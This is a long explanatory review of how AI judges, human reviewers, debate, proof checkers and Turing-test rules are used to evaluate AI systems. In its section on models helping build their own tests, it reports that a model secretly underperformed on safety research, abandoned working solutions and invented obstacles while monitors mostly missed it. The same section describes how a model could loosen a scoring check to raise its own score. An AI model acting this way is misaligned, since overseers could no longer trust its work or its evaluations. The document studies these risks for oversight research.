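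The judges' uncertainty explained most of their apparent bias towards their own answers. On reading questions, Qwen2.5-7B favoured its own wrong answers 30% of the time, but it favoured other models' wrong answers even more often. Gemma 2 9B kept more of its bias on general requests, where it fell from 43.5% to 22.9%. Across reruns of four earlier studies, uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and half of the results lost statistical significance.

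This means the judges show little bias toward their own answers, but it doesn't make their verdicts more accurate. Accepting wrong answers from every model inflates scores, and so does accepting only one's own. If Roytburg and colleagues are right, replacing a judge with an equally error-prone model from another company would remove only a small part of the error.

More recent tests still find some self-preference. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models answered medical questions and ranked one another's answers. Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the rest of the panel did, by 0.32 to 2.94 places. The quality of a model's answers did not predict the size of the effect. But part of the gap may be disagreement about medicine rather than bias, since the panel's ranking is not an answer key. An earlier comparison, *UDA* (2025), found that some judges rated their own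 answers higher than other judges did, and some rated them lower.

*K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of requests from scientists, shows how to measure a judge's preference for its own answers without an answer key, while allowing for the judge's strictness and the answers' quality. Suppose a judge gives its own answers 8 on average and everyone else's 6, while the other judges give those same answers 7 and 6. The judge puts its own answers two points ahead and the other judges put them one point ahead, so its self-preference is one point. By this measure, Grok 4.5 favoured itself by only 0.11 points. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, second of nine, while both other judges ranked it fourth. The design could not show whether Sol recognised a related model or simply disagreed about quality.

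Hiding the name of the model that wrote an answer is an easy precaution against self-preference. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models judge sets of rules for a story. The rules came from a common list, so writing style could not reveal which model had chosen them. Self-preference disappeared when the sets had no names attached. Labelling a set as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another model's lowered it, whether or not the label was true. In ordinary answers, writing style could still reveal the model even if its name is hidden.

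It is less clear whether reasoning at length before the verdict helps. Chen and colleagues found that it reduced harmful self-preference, but Roytburg and colleagues found little evidence of such a reduction once they applied their control. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), more reasoning made two commercial judges slightly more accurate but, if anything, increased their self-preference.

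### Mistakes that models share

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often different models make the same mistakes, using the answers of 71 models on one leaderboard to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the models agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

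Models from the same company or with the same underlying design shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their companies and designs differed. The best available judge may therefore be among the models most likely to share the errors of the best available system.

When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark other models' answers, each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, whose wrong answers often matched its own, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. They recommend measuring this error against known answers for each pair of judge and judged model.

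A judge can show the same bias even when it does more than compare answers with its own. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), nine AI judges marked the written answers of 39 models without seeing the correct answers. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers as correct when they came from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, but only 67% when they came from Llama 3.1 70B. On a multiple-choice version of the same questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama 3.1 70B scored 51%.

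To see how general this was, Goel and colleagues needed a measure of similarity that did not rise simply because both models were accurate. Their measure has the same form as kappa, but it calculates chance agreement from the two models' accuracy. It also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gave to each option. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself. After they adjusted for the models' accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks still ranged from 0.35 to 0.65, and it was generally weaker for larger judges. They also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

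Both studies may overstate how much models share misconceptions. Some wrong options are tempting to anyone, including people. The answer key can also be wrong, and then two models that both give the correct answer appear to share an error. This would affect accurate models most. But neither possibility explains why models make more similar errors when they come from the same company or share a design.

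The studies also did not compare models' errors with those of human experts. Kim and colleagues cite the closest evidence, Wenger and Kenett's finding that models' responses to creative tasks resemble one another much more than people's do. A panel of people should therefore offer more variety than a panel of models, but no one has measured how often the people would choose the same wrong answer as the system under test.

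### How a leaderboard drifts

Developers can also build a judge's preferences into the system it will later evaluate. Laura Dietz, a computer scientist at the University of New Hampshire, has studied this in search engines, where researchers traditionally paid people to decide whether each document was relevant to a query. AI judges now do much of that work. Developers have also found that the same kind of judge works well inside a search engine, because it can put the most relevant documents first.

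In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) showed what happens when the same AI judge both ranks search results and evaluates them. They took systems research groups had entered in a 2024 competition and used an AI judge called Umbrela to reorder each system's results. The reordered results scored better against human assessors' relevance labels, so this was a sensible way to build a search engine.

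Dietz and colleagues then scored the reordered results with Umbrela. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1, but only between 0.68 and 0.72 when scored with the human labels. The reordering did improve the results, but Umbrela's scores greatly overstated the improvement. Umbrela's ranking also differed from the human ranking in 18% of pairs of systems, more than twice as often as before the reordering. Using the same judge to both reorder and score the results is an extreme case, and a different judge should distort the evaluation less.

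Dietz, in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, describes how AI judges' scores can become misleading across a whole field without anyone cheating. Researchers first show, in a fair test, that an AI judge ranks existing systems much as people do. Because the judge works well, developers build similar ones into their systems, which makes the systems better. But the researchers tested the judge on older systems that did not contain it. A new system's high score partly reflects access to the judge's own signal, so companies may adopt a worse system because it scores higher. Dietz compares this to defining the relevant documents as the top 20 results of one search method, which would then get a perfect score.

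Once every leading system passes every check an AI judge can make, the judge can no longer tell them apart, even if one is much better. Dietz recommends keeping the judge separate from the systems it scores and testing it against new human judgments of current systems in every round of evaluation.

She adds that human judgement is safer because developers cannot build it into a system as a reusable component in the same way. That is only partly true, since developers already train chatbots on human preferences, but they cannot build in a judgement that nobody has made yet. Human judges therefore offer more protection when their judgements are new than when they repeat preferences already in the training data.

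### Marking olympiad proofs

Mathematical proofs are hard to judge because a long argument can look right and still contain a fatal gap. In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues had experienced human judges mark models' solutions to the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, earned about a quarter of the marks, and the others earned less than 5%. The researchers then gave the same solutions and a marking scheme to two AI graders, o3-mini and Claude 3.7. Both inflated the scores, by up to a factor of 20.

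Later graders have done much better. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), from an overlapping team, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly judged whether proofs were valid about 85% of the time, compared with about 90% for human judges. The 96% agreement that Norman and colleagues report for Gemini 3.1 Pro on JudgeBench also suggests improvement, although choosing the correct one of two answers is easier than finding the flaw in a single proof. These results show that the gap has narrowed greatly, but not that it has closed for new olympiad proofs. If a proof is written in a formal language, a proof checker can check whether it is correct instead.

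### Where AI judges match people

An imperfect AI judge may still be better than the people who would otherwise do the marking. Dev and colleagues compared GPT-4.1 with small groups of non-experts, using experts' marks as the ground truth. Three administrative assistants marked 47 essays each, and three research assistants with little biology training marked 48 answers to specialised biology questions. Both groups used the same rubrics as the model.

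On the essays, GPT-4.1's marks were closer to the experts' than the assistants' were. Its average error was 3 percentage points of the scale lower, which was statistically significant but amounted to less than a fifth of a mark. On the biology answers, its error was about 5 points lower in a simple comparison, but after adjustment for differences between individual graders, the gap shrank to 1.5 points and was no longer significant. The model was over a thousand times faster and cheaper. Even at crowdworkers' lower rates, human graders would have cost more than 400 times as much.

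Dev and colleagues call the comparison a preliminary pilot because each group had only three people. The tasks also favoured the judge. School pupils wrote the essays, and Mistral-7B, a small and fairly weak model, wrote the biology answers. GPT-4.1 was marking work by less capable writers, and the mathematical limit on how many human labels a judge can save is much less strict in that case. Someone checking a claim of AGI would be using a judge to mark work by a more capable system.

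The report's other main finding is that elaborate instructions often made the judge worse. On a test of whether models had complied with harmful requests, GPT-4.1's average error was about 10% of the scale with the plain rubric. When Dev and colleagues had a language model rewrite the rubric in more detail, the error rose to 44%. An automatic method meant to improve the prompt raised it to 47%. A judge that does well in one study may do badly in another with different instructions, so testers need to validate the prompt as well as the model.

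OpenAI has compared AI graders with experts on work much closer to what a claim of AGI involves. Its GDPval benchmark (2025) uses tasks from 44 occupations, such as drafting a legal brief. Experts from each occupation compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. OpenAI's automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time, and the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. The five-point gap is small, but neither figure is high. If chance alone would produce 50% agreement, kappa would be 0.32 for the grader and 0.42 for the experts. OpenAI did not consider the grader reliable enough to replace the experts.

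The results were better for the medical benchmark HealthBench, where the grader, GPT-4.1, only had to decide whether an answer met each of the physicians' criteria. OpenAI compared GPT-4.1's decisions with those of physicians, using a score that gives equal weight to criteria met and criteria missed, with 1 as a perfect result. GPT-4.1 scored 0.71 and did better than the average physician in five of the seven areas the benchmark covers. On this task, it agreed with physicians about as well as a typical physician did.

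*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* found that judges on HealthBench favoured their own answers over others of similar quality, even when grading against detailed criteria. A grader can therefore match physicians on average and still favour its own maker's model in a close comparison with a rival's.

### What panels and reference answers repair

Mixed panels are a natural remedy for favouritism. Dietz and colleagues suggest taking the majority verdict of several models and leaving out any judge related to the system under evaluation. *K-Bench*, in which two of the three judges were also contestants, recommends either excluding contestants from the panel or adding enough neutral judges that contestants cannot form a majority.

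A panel is much less able to correct mistakes that its members share. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so correct models were often outvoted. The study tested models on answering questions rather than judging answers, but a panel of judges with the same misconceptions would have the same problem. Adding models from more companies would help only if their knowledge differed.

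Human-written reference answers can correct errors that models share, because they add outside information. *Which LLM-as-a-Judge Should I (Not) Adopt?*, a practical guide from the University of New Hampshire, recommends that experts list the pieces of information a good answer must contain, which search researchers call nuggets. The AI judge then only checks whether each nugget appears. For a question about a drug, a pharmacist might list the maximum dose and two dangerous interactions. A judge that had learned the wrong dose could still detect that an answer's figure differed from the pharmacist's.

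The method depends on the quality of the list. An answer gets no credit for a correct point the expert didn't think of, and a mistake in the list affects every score. Dietz adds that the list must contain something a language model could not have guessed. If the system and the judge could both produce the list from the question alone, the person who wrote it has added no independent check. She concedes that such lists are becoming harder for people to write as models improve.

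Having a model draft the nuggets for an expert to approve saves time, but an expert who approves a plausible list without much thought puts the model's blind spots back into the test. *Which LLM-as-a-Judge Should I (Not) Adopt?* suggests that the expert write first and AI then extend the work to similar cases.

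## Evidence on people who judge with machine help

An expert who approves an answer key drafted by a model may correct the model's mistakes or adopt them. Experiments can show which happens more often. The result matters beyond claims of AGI, because many organisations already mix human and machine checking.

### How developers check their agents

For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2026), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues asked people who build AI agents how they evaluate those agents. Thirty-one answered about a system in use or on trial. Of these, 74% relied on people, 52% used an AI judge and 42% used fixed rules. Respondents could name several methods, and 39% combined people with an AI judge. The survey ran in 2025 and reached people largely through the researchers' own networks and events. With only 31 answers, each percentage could easily be off by 15 points.

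The researchers also interviewed 20 teams. Every team that used an AI judge paired it with human review. The judge gave each response a confidence score, and experts reviewed the responses with low scores plus a random sample of the rest. The random sample matters because an AI judge can be confident and wrong, and experts who reviewed only the low-scoring responses would miss those errors.

Many teams rely on people to judge an AI agent's work because no other method can. A coding agent's work either passes its software tests or fails them, but there is no comparable test for an agent that prepares requests for insurance approval. Its developers may learn of a mistake only when a patient's approval is delayed or somebody loses money.

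Outsiders can seldom tell whether the checker is independent of the agent. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 public documents about AI agents, 46 of them research papers, for evidence that whatever checked the agent's work was separate from the part that did it, or used meaningfully different information. The evidence was clear in four documents, partial in 36, unclear in 20 and absent in two; the question did not apply to the remaining one. By comparison, 40 documents clearly described the tools an agent could use.

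One person did all the coding, and the documents were not a representative sample. The systems may have checks that nobody wrote about, so the result describes what the public can see rather than how companies build agents. A check run by a person is not necessarily independent either, because a reviewer who reads only the agent's summary of its work can miss whatever the summary leaves out.

### Critics and debaters

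McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether an AI critic could help people find errors in computer code (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). They needed errors whose location they already knew, so they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each one. Other reviewers, with a median of five years' experience in the programming language, then looked for the bugs, typically spending about 50 minutes on each piece of code.

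CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to write critiques, caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than these reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. When reviewers started from its critique and edited it, they caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. They often deleted its comments but less often added their own, so they mainly filtered out its mistakes. OpenAI reports that a second reviewer preferred the joint critiques to those of unassisted people more than 60% of the time.

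A critic gives the judge one point of view, and a debate gives two. Debate relies on the assumption that a lie is harder to defend than to refute. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this with human judges, who chose between two answers to a question about a science-fiction story they could not read. Two copies of GPT-4 Turbo, which could read the story, argued for opposite answers. They could quote from it, and software marked each quotation that appeared in the text.

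Without help, people chose the right answer 60% of the time. They reached 78% after questioning a single AI adviser that argued for the right answer in half the cases and the wrong one in the rest. After a debate, they reached 88%. AI judges scored 48%, 54% and 76% under the same three conditions. In further tests, more persuasive debaters made AI judges more accurate, but a more persuasive single adviser made them less accurate.

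Debate had two advantages in this experiment that it would often lack elsewhere. The debaters knew more than the judges only because they had read the story, and a judge who doubted a quotation could rely on the software's mark. In a dispute about whether a research plan will work, for example, debaters would have no text to quote.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a newer experiment without a hidden story, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known scientific and technological developments. The researchers arranged for about half the human judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single AI adviser made no significant difference, with accuracy at 51.3% before and 48.8% after.

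The improvement is encouraging, but guessing between two answers would give 50% accuracy. Combining several people's votes and giving confident judges more weight produced the best result, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting judges discuss the debate did not improve their accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

AI judges benefited less reliably. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but lowered the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. GPT-5.2 was far more accurate without any debate than the people were after one, although the paper's title could suggest that people are better judges of a debate. The comparison is unfair to the people because the researchers made sure half of them began with a false belief.

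An earlier study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), compared human judges with AI judges given matching personas, using claims about COVID-19. After a debate, the people were right 70.1% of the time and the AI judges 78.5%. Debate again helped people more than a single adviser did. The experiments support using debate to help human judges, but they give no reason to prefer human judges to AI ones.

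### When two judges are better than one

*READY or Not* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies, which found that people and AI systems working together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Three recent projects looked for ways to improve the combined result.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) asked people and an AI fact-checker whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used questions about knowledge, long texts and deception. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on tasks such as spotting a deceptive model or an unsafe plan.

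| Study | People alone | AI alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues, all sentences | 80.6% | 87.7% | 91.3% |
| Xu and colleagues, all questions | 49.9% | 68.9% | 69.3% |
| Xu and colleagues, questions on which the AI was least sure | 28.4% | 37.7% | 38.3% |
| Shi and colleagues, all tasks | 62.5% | 65.3% | 61.7% or 64.5% |

In the first two rows, a rule selected either the AI's answer or the people's. In the last two, people saw the AI's suggestions and decided for themselves. The bottom row gives one figure for each of two kinds of help.

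People who judge with machine help could do better, because people and models make different mistakes. Shi and colleagues measured how strongly two judges' errors coincided, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they are wrong on exactly the same items. The figure was 0.41 for people and a model, and 0.60 for two models from different companies. This supports the argument that a human check is more independent than a second AI, although the people were paid online workers rather than experts.

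People were right and Anthropic's Sonnet model was wrong on 12.7% of the items. Someone who always knew which of them to trust would have been right 78.0% of the time, far more often than either alone, but it is hard to know when to overrule the model.

Jain and colleagues used the AI's consistency to decide when to rely on people instead. Their AI fact-checker judged each sentence up to 50 times, and they measured its confidence as the share of runs that gave its most common verdict. When confidence was 62% or lower, as it was for 280 of the 1,918 sentences, they used the human majority's verdict. On those sentences, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and people 71.3%, so the switch raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. It rose to 91.3% when the people could also see the web pages and quotations the AI had found. The researchers chose the 62% threshold because it worked best on these same sentences,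 which probably inflates the result a little, but other thresholds also beat the AI alone.

The same idea barely helped in the other two projects. The model that Xu and colleagues used was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence was a poor guide to when people should take over. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and type of help. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better single source.

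Machine help has worked well where people could look up the answer to a narrow question. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers checked whether the paperwork in debt cases met a list of legal requirements before a court ruled against someone who had not responded. An AI assistant that cited the relevant documents raised their accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and reduced their errors about debtors' addresses by 48%.

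More open-ended work produced a less favourable result. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* describes an experiment in which 288 researchers in 103 teams tried to reproduce social science findings. Teams with an AI assistant did better than teams led by AI, but no better than teams working without AI.

Comparisons with unaided people can also credit AI with the work of ordinary software. If bank staff start using fixed tests and an AI agent at the same time and find more faults in the bank's lending models, the improvement may be due entirely to the tests. Ahmadi Achachlouei (2026), in *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation*, proposes crediting the agent only with faults that the fixed tests did not report. In a demonstration, a script that merely repeated the test results found three of five faults by the usual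 count and none by the stricter one. No one has yet applied the method to a real AI agent, but it would suit evaluations of AI systems, where people commonly combine answer keys with AI judges.

### Anchoring on the machine's suggestion

People who see a suggestion before they decide tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. To find out what causes this, Jain and colleagues showed some people only the AI fact-checker's evidence and showed others its reasoning, verdict or confidence as well.

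When the AI was right, people who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When the AI was wrong, the same help made them significantly less accurate than people without help. People who saw only the evidence gained less when the AI was right (79.3%), but were no less accurate than people without help when it was wrong (64.0%, compared with 61.5%). Showing people two outputs that argued for opposite verdicts removed both the harm and the benefit.

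Overall accuracy can hide this effect. In Shi and colleagues' study, Sonnet got about 65 of every 100 items right. Groups of three people without help answered about 50 of those 65 correctly, and 13 of the other 35. Groups that saw three candidate answers from Sonnet got about 55 of the 65 but only 7 of the 35. The totals were nearly the same, about 63 without help and 62 with it, but the groups with help got roughly half as many of the items Sonnet had missed.

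Shi and colleagues describe this comparison as observational, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the fall. But the fall appeared with both kinds of help, and offering alternatives did little to prevent it. When Sonnet's favourite answer was wrong but another candidate was right, people who picked one of the candidates chose the right one only 11% of the time on one dataset and 16% on another, even though they could not see which answer Sonnet preferred. People also became worse at recognising detailed unsafe plans, identifying 89.7% without help but 81.2% or 84.9% with it.

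For someone checking a claim of AGI, these lost corrections matter more than the average. A human judge is most useful when the system is wrong and another AI would miss the error. If the assistant makes the same mistakes as the system, its suggestions will steer the judge towards the errors the judge is there to catch.

Two remedies that seem sensible are having the assistant present evidence without a verdict and having the judge record an opinion before seeing the AI's. The experiment by Jain and colleagues supports the first, at least for fact-checking by people with little practice. When they repeated it after their pool of raters had gained experience, unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Evidence no longer helped on the doubtful sentences, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate. Help that suits novices may therefore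 be wrong for an expert panel.

### When the help is withdrawn

Regular use of an assistant might also weaken people's own judgement. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, separates this effect from the tool's usefulness. Suppose people are right 85% of the time with a tool and 65% without it. The 20-point difference shows how useful the tool is, but not whether it has harmed their skill. To find that out, researchers need a second group that spent the same time practising without the tool. If that group later scores 75% on new cases, using the tool has reduced the first group's learning by 10 points. If it also scores 65%, the tool has not reduced their learning.

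Few studies make this second comparison cleanly. A widely discussed warning comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for growths called adenomas. Trattner reports that doctors working without AI found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their hospitals introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The fall is large, but other things may have changed over the same period.

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) followed people for four weeks. AI help made them about 21 points more accurate at telling true information from false. Their accuracy on new items judged without help, straight after using the AI, was 15.3 points lower in the fourth week than at the start. Their accuracy at the beginning of each session did not fall in the same way, so they seem to have recovered between sessions. The study had no group that went without AI for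 the four weeks, so the cause of the decline is uncertain.

In *Althea* (2026), some people checked claims with a chatbot and others searched the web themselves. In a second session, those who had searched the web were right 77.1% of the time, while the two chatbot groups scored 57.5% and 58.3%. The chatbot groups did no better than a control group when they judged new claims without any tool. The chatbot therefore helped people with particular claims but did not teach them how to check others.

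How people use AI help may matter as much as whether they have it. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) studied people who solved game-like problems with an AI assistant. Those who asked for solutions tended to do worse afterwards on their own, while those who explained their thinking tended to do better. This is only a correlation, and weaker players may simply ask for more solutions. But Trattner describes an experiment in school mathematics in which unrestricted AI help lowered later unaided performance, while a tutor designed to support learning largely avoided the harm. In another experiment, on a decision-making task, researchers found no loss of skill.

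The evidence gives evaluators a reason to keep some experts in regular practice without AI, though it does not show that machine help generally makes people worse judges. Researchers need unaided human verdicts to test AI judges, and experts who depend on those judges may no longer be able to judge without help.

### What a proof checker leaves to people

The case for machine help is strongest in mathematics. People or AI systems can write definitions, theorems and proofs in Lean, a programming language and widely used proof checker. Its kernel, a small central program, uses fixed rules to check that each step follows from the definitions, axioms and earlier results. The kernel rejects a formal proof with a missing step, whereas AI graders can still overlook a gap in a proof written in ordinary language.

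Lean does not check whether the formal theorem matches what its author meant. For example, Lean's usual subtraction on non-negative whole numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. A formula that looks right to a mathematician can mean something different under that convention. A theorem can also be true only because nothing satisfies its assumptions. Any claim holds for every number that is both greater than 5 and less than 3, because there are no such numbers. Someone has to read the definitions and assumptions and compare them with the original question.

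Much can depend on this reading, as the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing, shows. The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) reports that the startup Physical Superintelligence proved it in early November 2026. The company's research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run. The theorem means that a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions on most random inputs with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs.

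Behind this result is a statement about polynomials. Take a polynomial f of degree d in n variables, each of which is either 1 or −1, and suppose that the value of f always lies between 0 and 1. The influence of a variable measures how much f changes, on average, when that variable changes sign. The conjecture states that at least one variable must have an influence no smaller than some fixed power of

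Var(f) / d

up to a constant factor, where Var(f) is the variance of f over all inputs. The link to quantum computing is that the probability that a quantum algorithm answers "yes" is a polynomial of this kind, and its degree is at most twice the number of times the algorithm reads the data. An ordinary computer can imitate the algorithm on most inputs by reading the most influential variable, then the most influential one that remains, and so on until the answer is nearly settled.

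The lower limit on influence must not depend on n, the number of variables. If it could shrink as n grew, the statement would be easy to prove. The influences of all the variables add up to at least about the variance, so at least one variable must have an influence of at least about 1/n of the variance. That weaker statement would not give the result about quantum computers. If someone wrote it into Lean by mistake, Lean would still accept a correct proof of it, and only a reader who knew what the conjecture was for would notice the mistake.

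Scott Aaronson, one of the two researchers the conjecture is named after, reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts have gone through the proof and understood it, and that it also has a Lean certificate. Lean rules out false steps that a tired reader might miss, while the experts can confirm that the theorem is the intended one and explain why it is true.

A correct proof is weak evidence that the system that found it is generally intelligent. The certificate would be the same if a person had written the proof, or if the system had failed at a thousand other problems first. It does not record how much guidance people gave, or how much of the success came from the model rather than the research system around it. Under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI, a perfect score in mathematics would contribute only 10% of the total.

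Formalising the claim of general intelligence would not solve the problem, because people disagree about what "general intelligence" means. Experts could judge whether the conjecture had been formalised correctly because they already agreed on what it said.

### Models that help to build their own tests

AI models can now write much of the software used to test AI systems. In Zhang, Hu and colleagues' *A2Eval* (2026), AI agents built a test for models that interpret images and video for robots. One group of agents sorted 24,519 existing questions by the ability each tested and kept 3,781. Another group wrote the code that ran the models and scored their answers. When the code failed to run, these agents corrected it until it worked.

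The shorter test's ranking of 13 models had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human evaluators' ranking, compared with 0.83 for the original questions. With so few models, a difference that small could be chance. The shorter test is still useful, because it matched the human ranking about as well and cost much less to run. The automatic check on the scoring code was weaker, because a program can run without errors and still give marks for wrong answers. The researchers therefore had to compare the code's output with known results, and found it 96.9% accurate.

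Commercial developers use models in similar work. Anthropic's staff used Claude Opus 4.6 to debug the software that was testing it, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure, according to the system card, the safety report released with the model in February 2026. The company acknowledged that a misaligned model, one whose aims differ from its developer's, could influence the tests meant to measure it.

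This risk can arise without bad intentions. Suppose a scoring program rejects some correct answers because of their formatting, and a model fixes it by loosening the comparison. The program may then accept wrong answers too, which would raise the model's own score. A person who reads only the model's description of the fix could easily approve it. A better check is to run the fixed program on answers that people have already marked, including plenty of wrong ones.

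A model can also affect an evaluation by doing the work badly. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had done worse on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10% of the graded items when the instructions presented the work as safety research, and about 16% when they presented it as research on making models more capable. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

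The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, which included teaching models to evade monitors. OpenAI says an open refusal would arguably have been right in many of these cases. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour, and the company has not found the exact cause. Researchers found the difference by giving the model equivalent tasks under two descriptions and comparing the results. People can run the same check on a model that helps to build tests.

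## Designs for tests run and judged by people

In most modern Turing tests, students or online workers chatted for a few minutes. A claim of general intelligence requires a more demanding test, and several people have designed stricter ones that are still judged by people.

### The Kurzweil–Kapor wager

The most detailed rules come from a 2002 bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who wagered that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029, and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, who wagered that none would. Turing had not specified how long the questioning should last or how skilled the judge should be. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out rules that fill some of these gaps.

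A three-person committee runs the test. Kurzweil and Kapor, or their delegates, fill two of the seats and choose a third member who can represent a middle position. The committee appoints three judges and three human foils. The foils compete with the computer to seem human and must be strangers to the judges. The committee also writes the detailed procedures, mainly to prevent cheating.

In each trial, three judges each interview all four candidates by text message for two hours per candidate, which makes 24 hours of interviewing. A full session has at least three trials, or at least 72 hours of interviewing. The computer and the human foils may all invent life stories.

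Every committee member, judge and foil must be "Human", which the rules define as a biological person without any enhancement from machine intelligence, whether inside the body (such as a neural implant) or outside it (such as a separate computer). A judge therefore cannot ask a chatbot for questions or run a candidate's replies through an AI-text detector.

The clause affects far more people now than it did in 2002. Read literally, it might exclude anyone who relies on AI at work, including many who know machines' habits best. Frequent users of ChatGPT were much better than other people at recognising AI-written articles, so the committee would probably get better judges if it read the clause as banning help only during the test.

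The computer must meet two conditions to pass. At least two of the three judges must call it human. Each judge also ranks the four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank must equal or exceed the medians of at least two foils. Suppose two judges call the computer human and the rankings are as follows.

| Candidate | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
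| Computer | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Foil A | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Foil B | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Foil C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The computer's median of 3 is higher than those of foils B and C, so it passes, even though foil A seemed more human.

With only three judges, the result depends a good deal on luck. Suppose the computer imitates people perfectly, so each judge ranks the candidates at random and calls the lowest one a machine. The computer then has a 9/16 chance of passing a trial, or about 56%. It would pass at least one of three trials 92% of the time, but all three only 18% of the time. Kurzweil's rules set the conditions for passing a single trial but not the number of trials in a session that the computer must pass, so the committee's decision on that number could determine who wins the bet.

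### Metaculus's long, informed, adversarial test

*Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020) asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus whether Kurzweil would win the bet. In October 2025 they gave him an 85% chance. They also expected an AI to pass a separate test, which Metaculus calls a long, informed, adversarial Turing test, in about May 2029.

"Long" means the AI communicates with the judges for at least two consecutive hours. "Informed" means all the judges and human participants have an expert understanding of current AI systems and how they fail. "Adversarial" means the judges sincerely try to unmask the AI and the human participants sincerely try to prove they are human. The test can use any medium that allows natural language, including speech or video.

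Requiring informed judges improves on the wager, which leaves the choice of judges to the committee. In experiments, judges who looked for known weaknesses of language models did better than those who relied on slang or small talk. The human participants' expertise matters too, because someone who knows what AI systems find hard can show the judges that they can do it.

The pass mark is low. At least half the judges must rate the AI as more human than at least a fifth of the human participants. With five human participants, the AI can pass even if the judges rate it less human than four of them.

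Metaculus does not fix the number of judges, which greatly affects a weak machine's chance of passing. Suppose each judge has an 80% chance of naming such a machine as the impostor among five people. With two judges, the machine passes if either gets it wrong, which happens 36% of the time. With 20 judges, at least ten must get it wrong, and the chance falls to about 0.3%. The question closes at the first credible report of a pass, so if several companies ran small tests, a lucky pass might well come first. Metaculus's administrators can reject a badly designed test, but they would have to decide for themselves how many judges are enough.

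### The Loebner Prize and Ng's test of work

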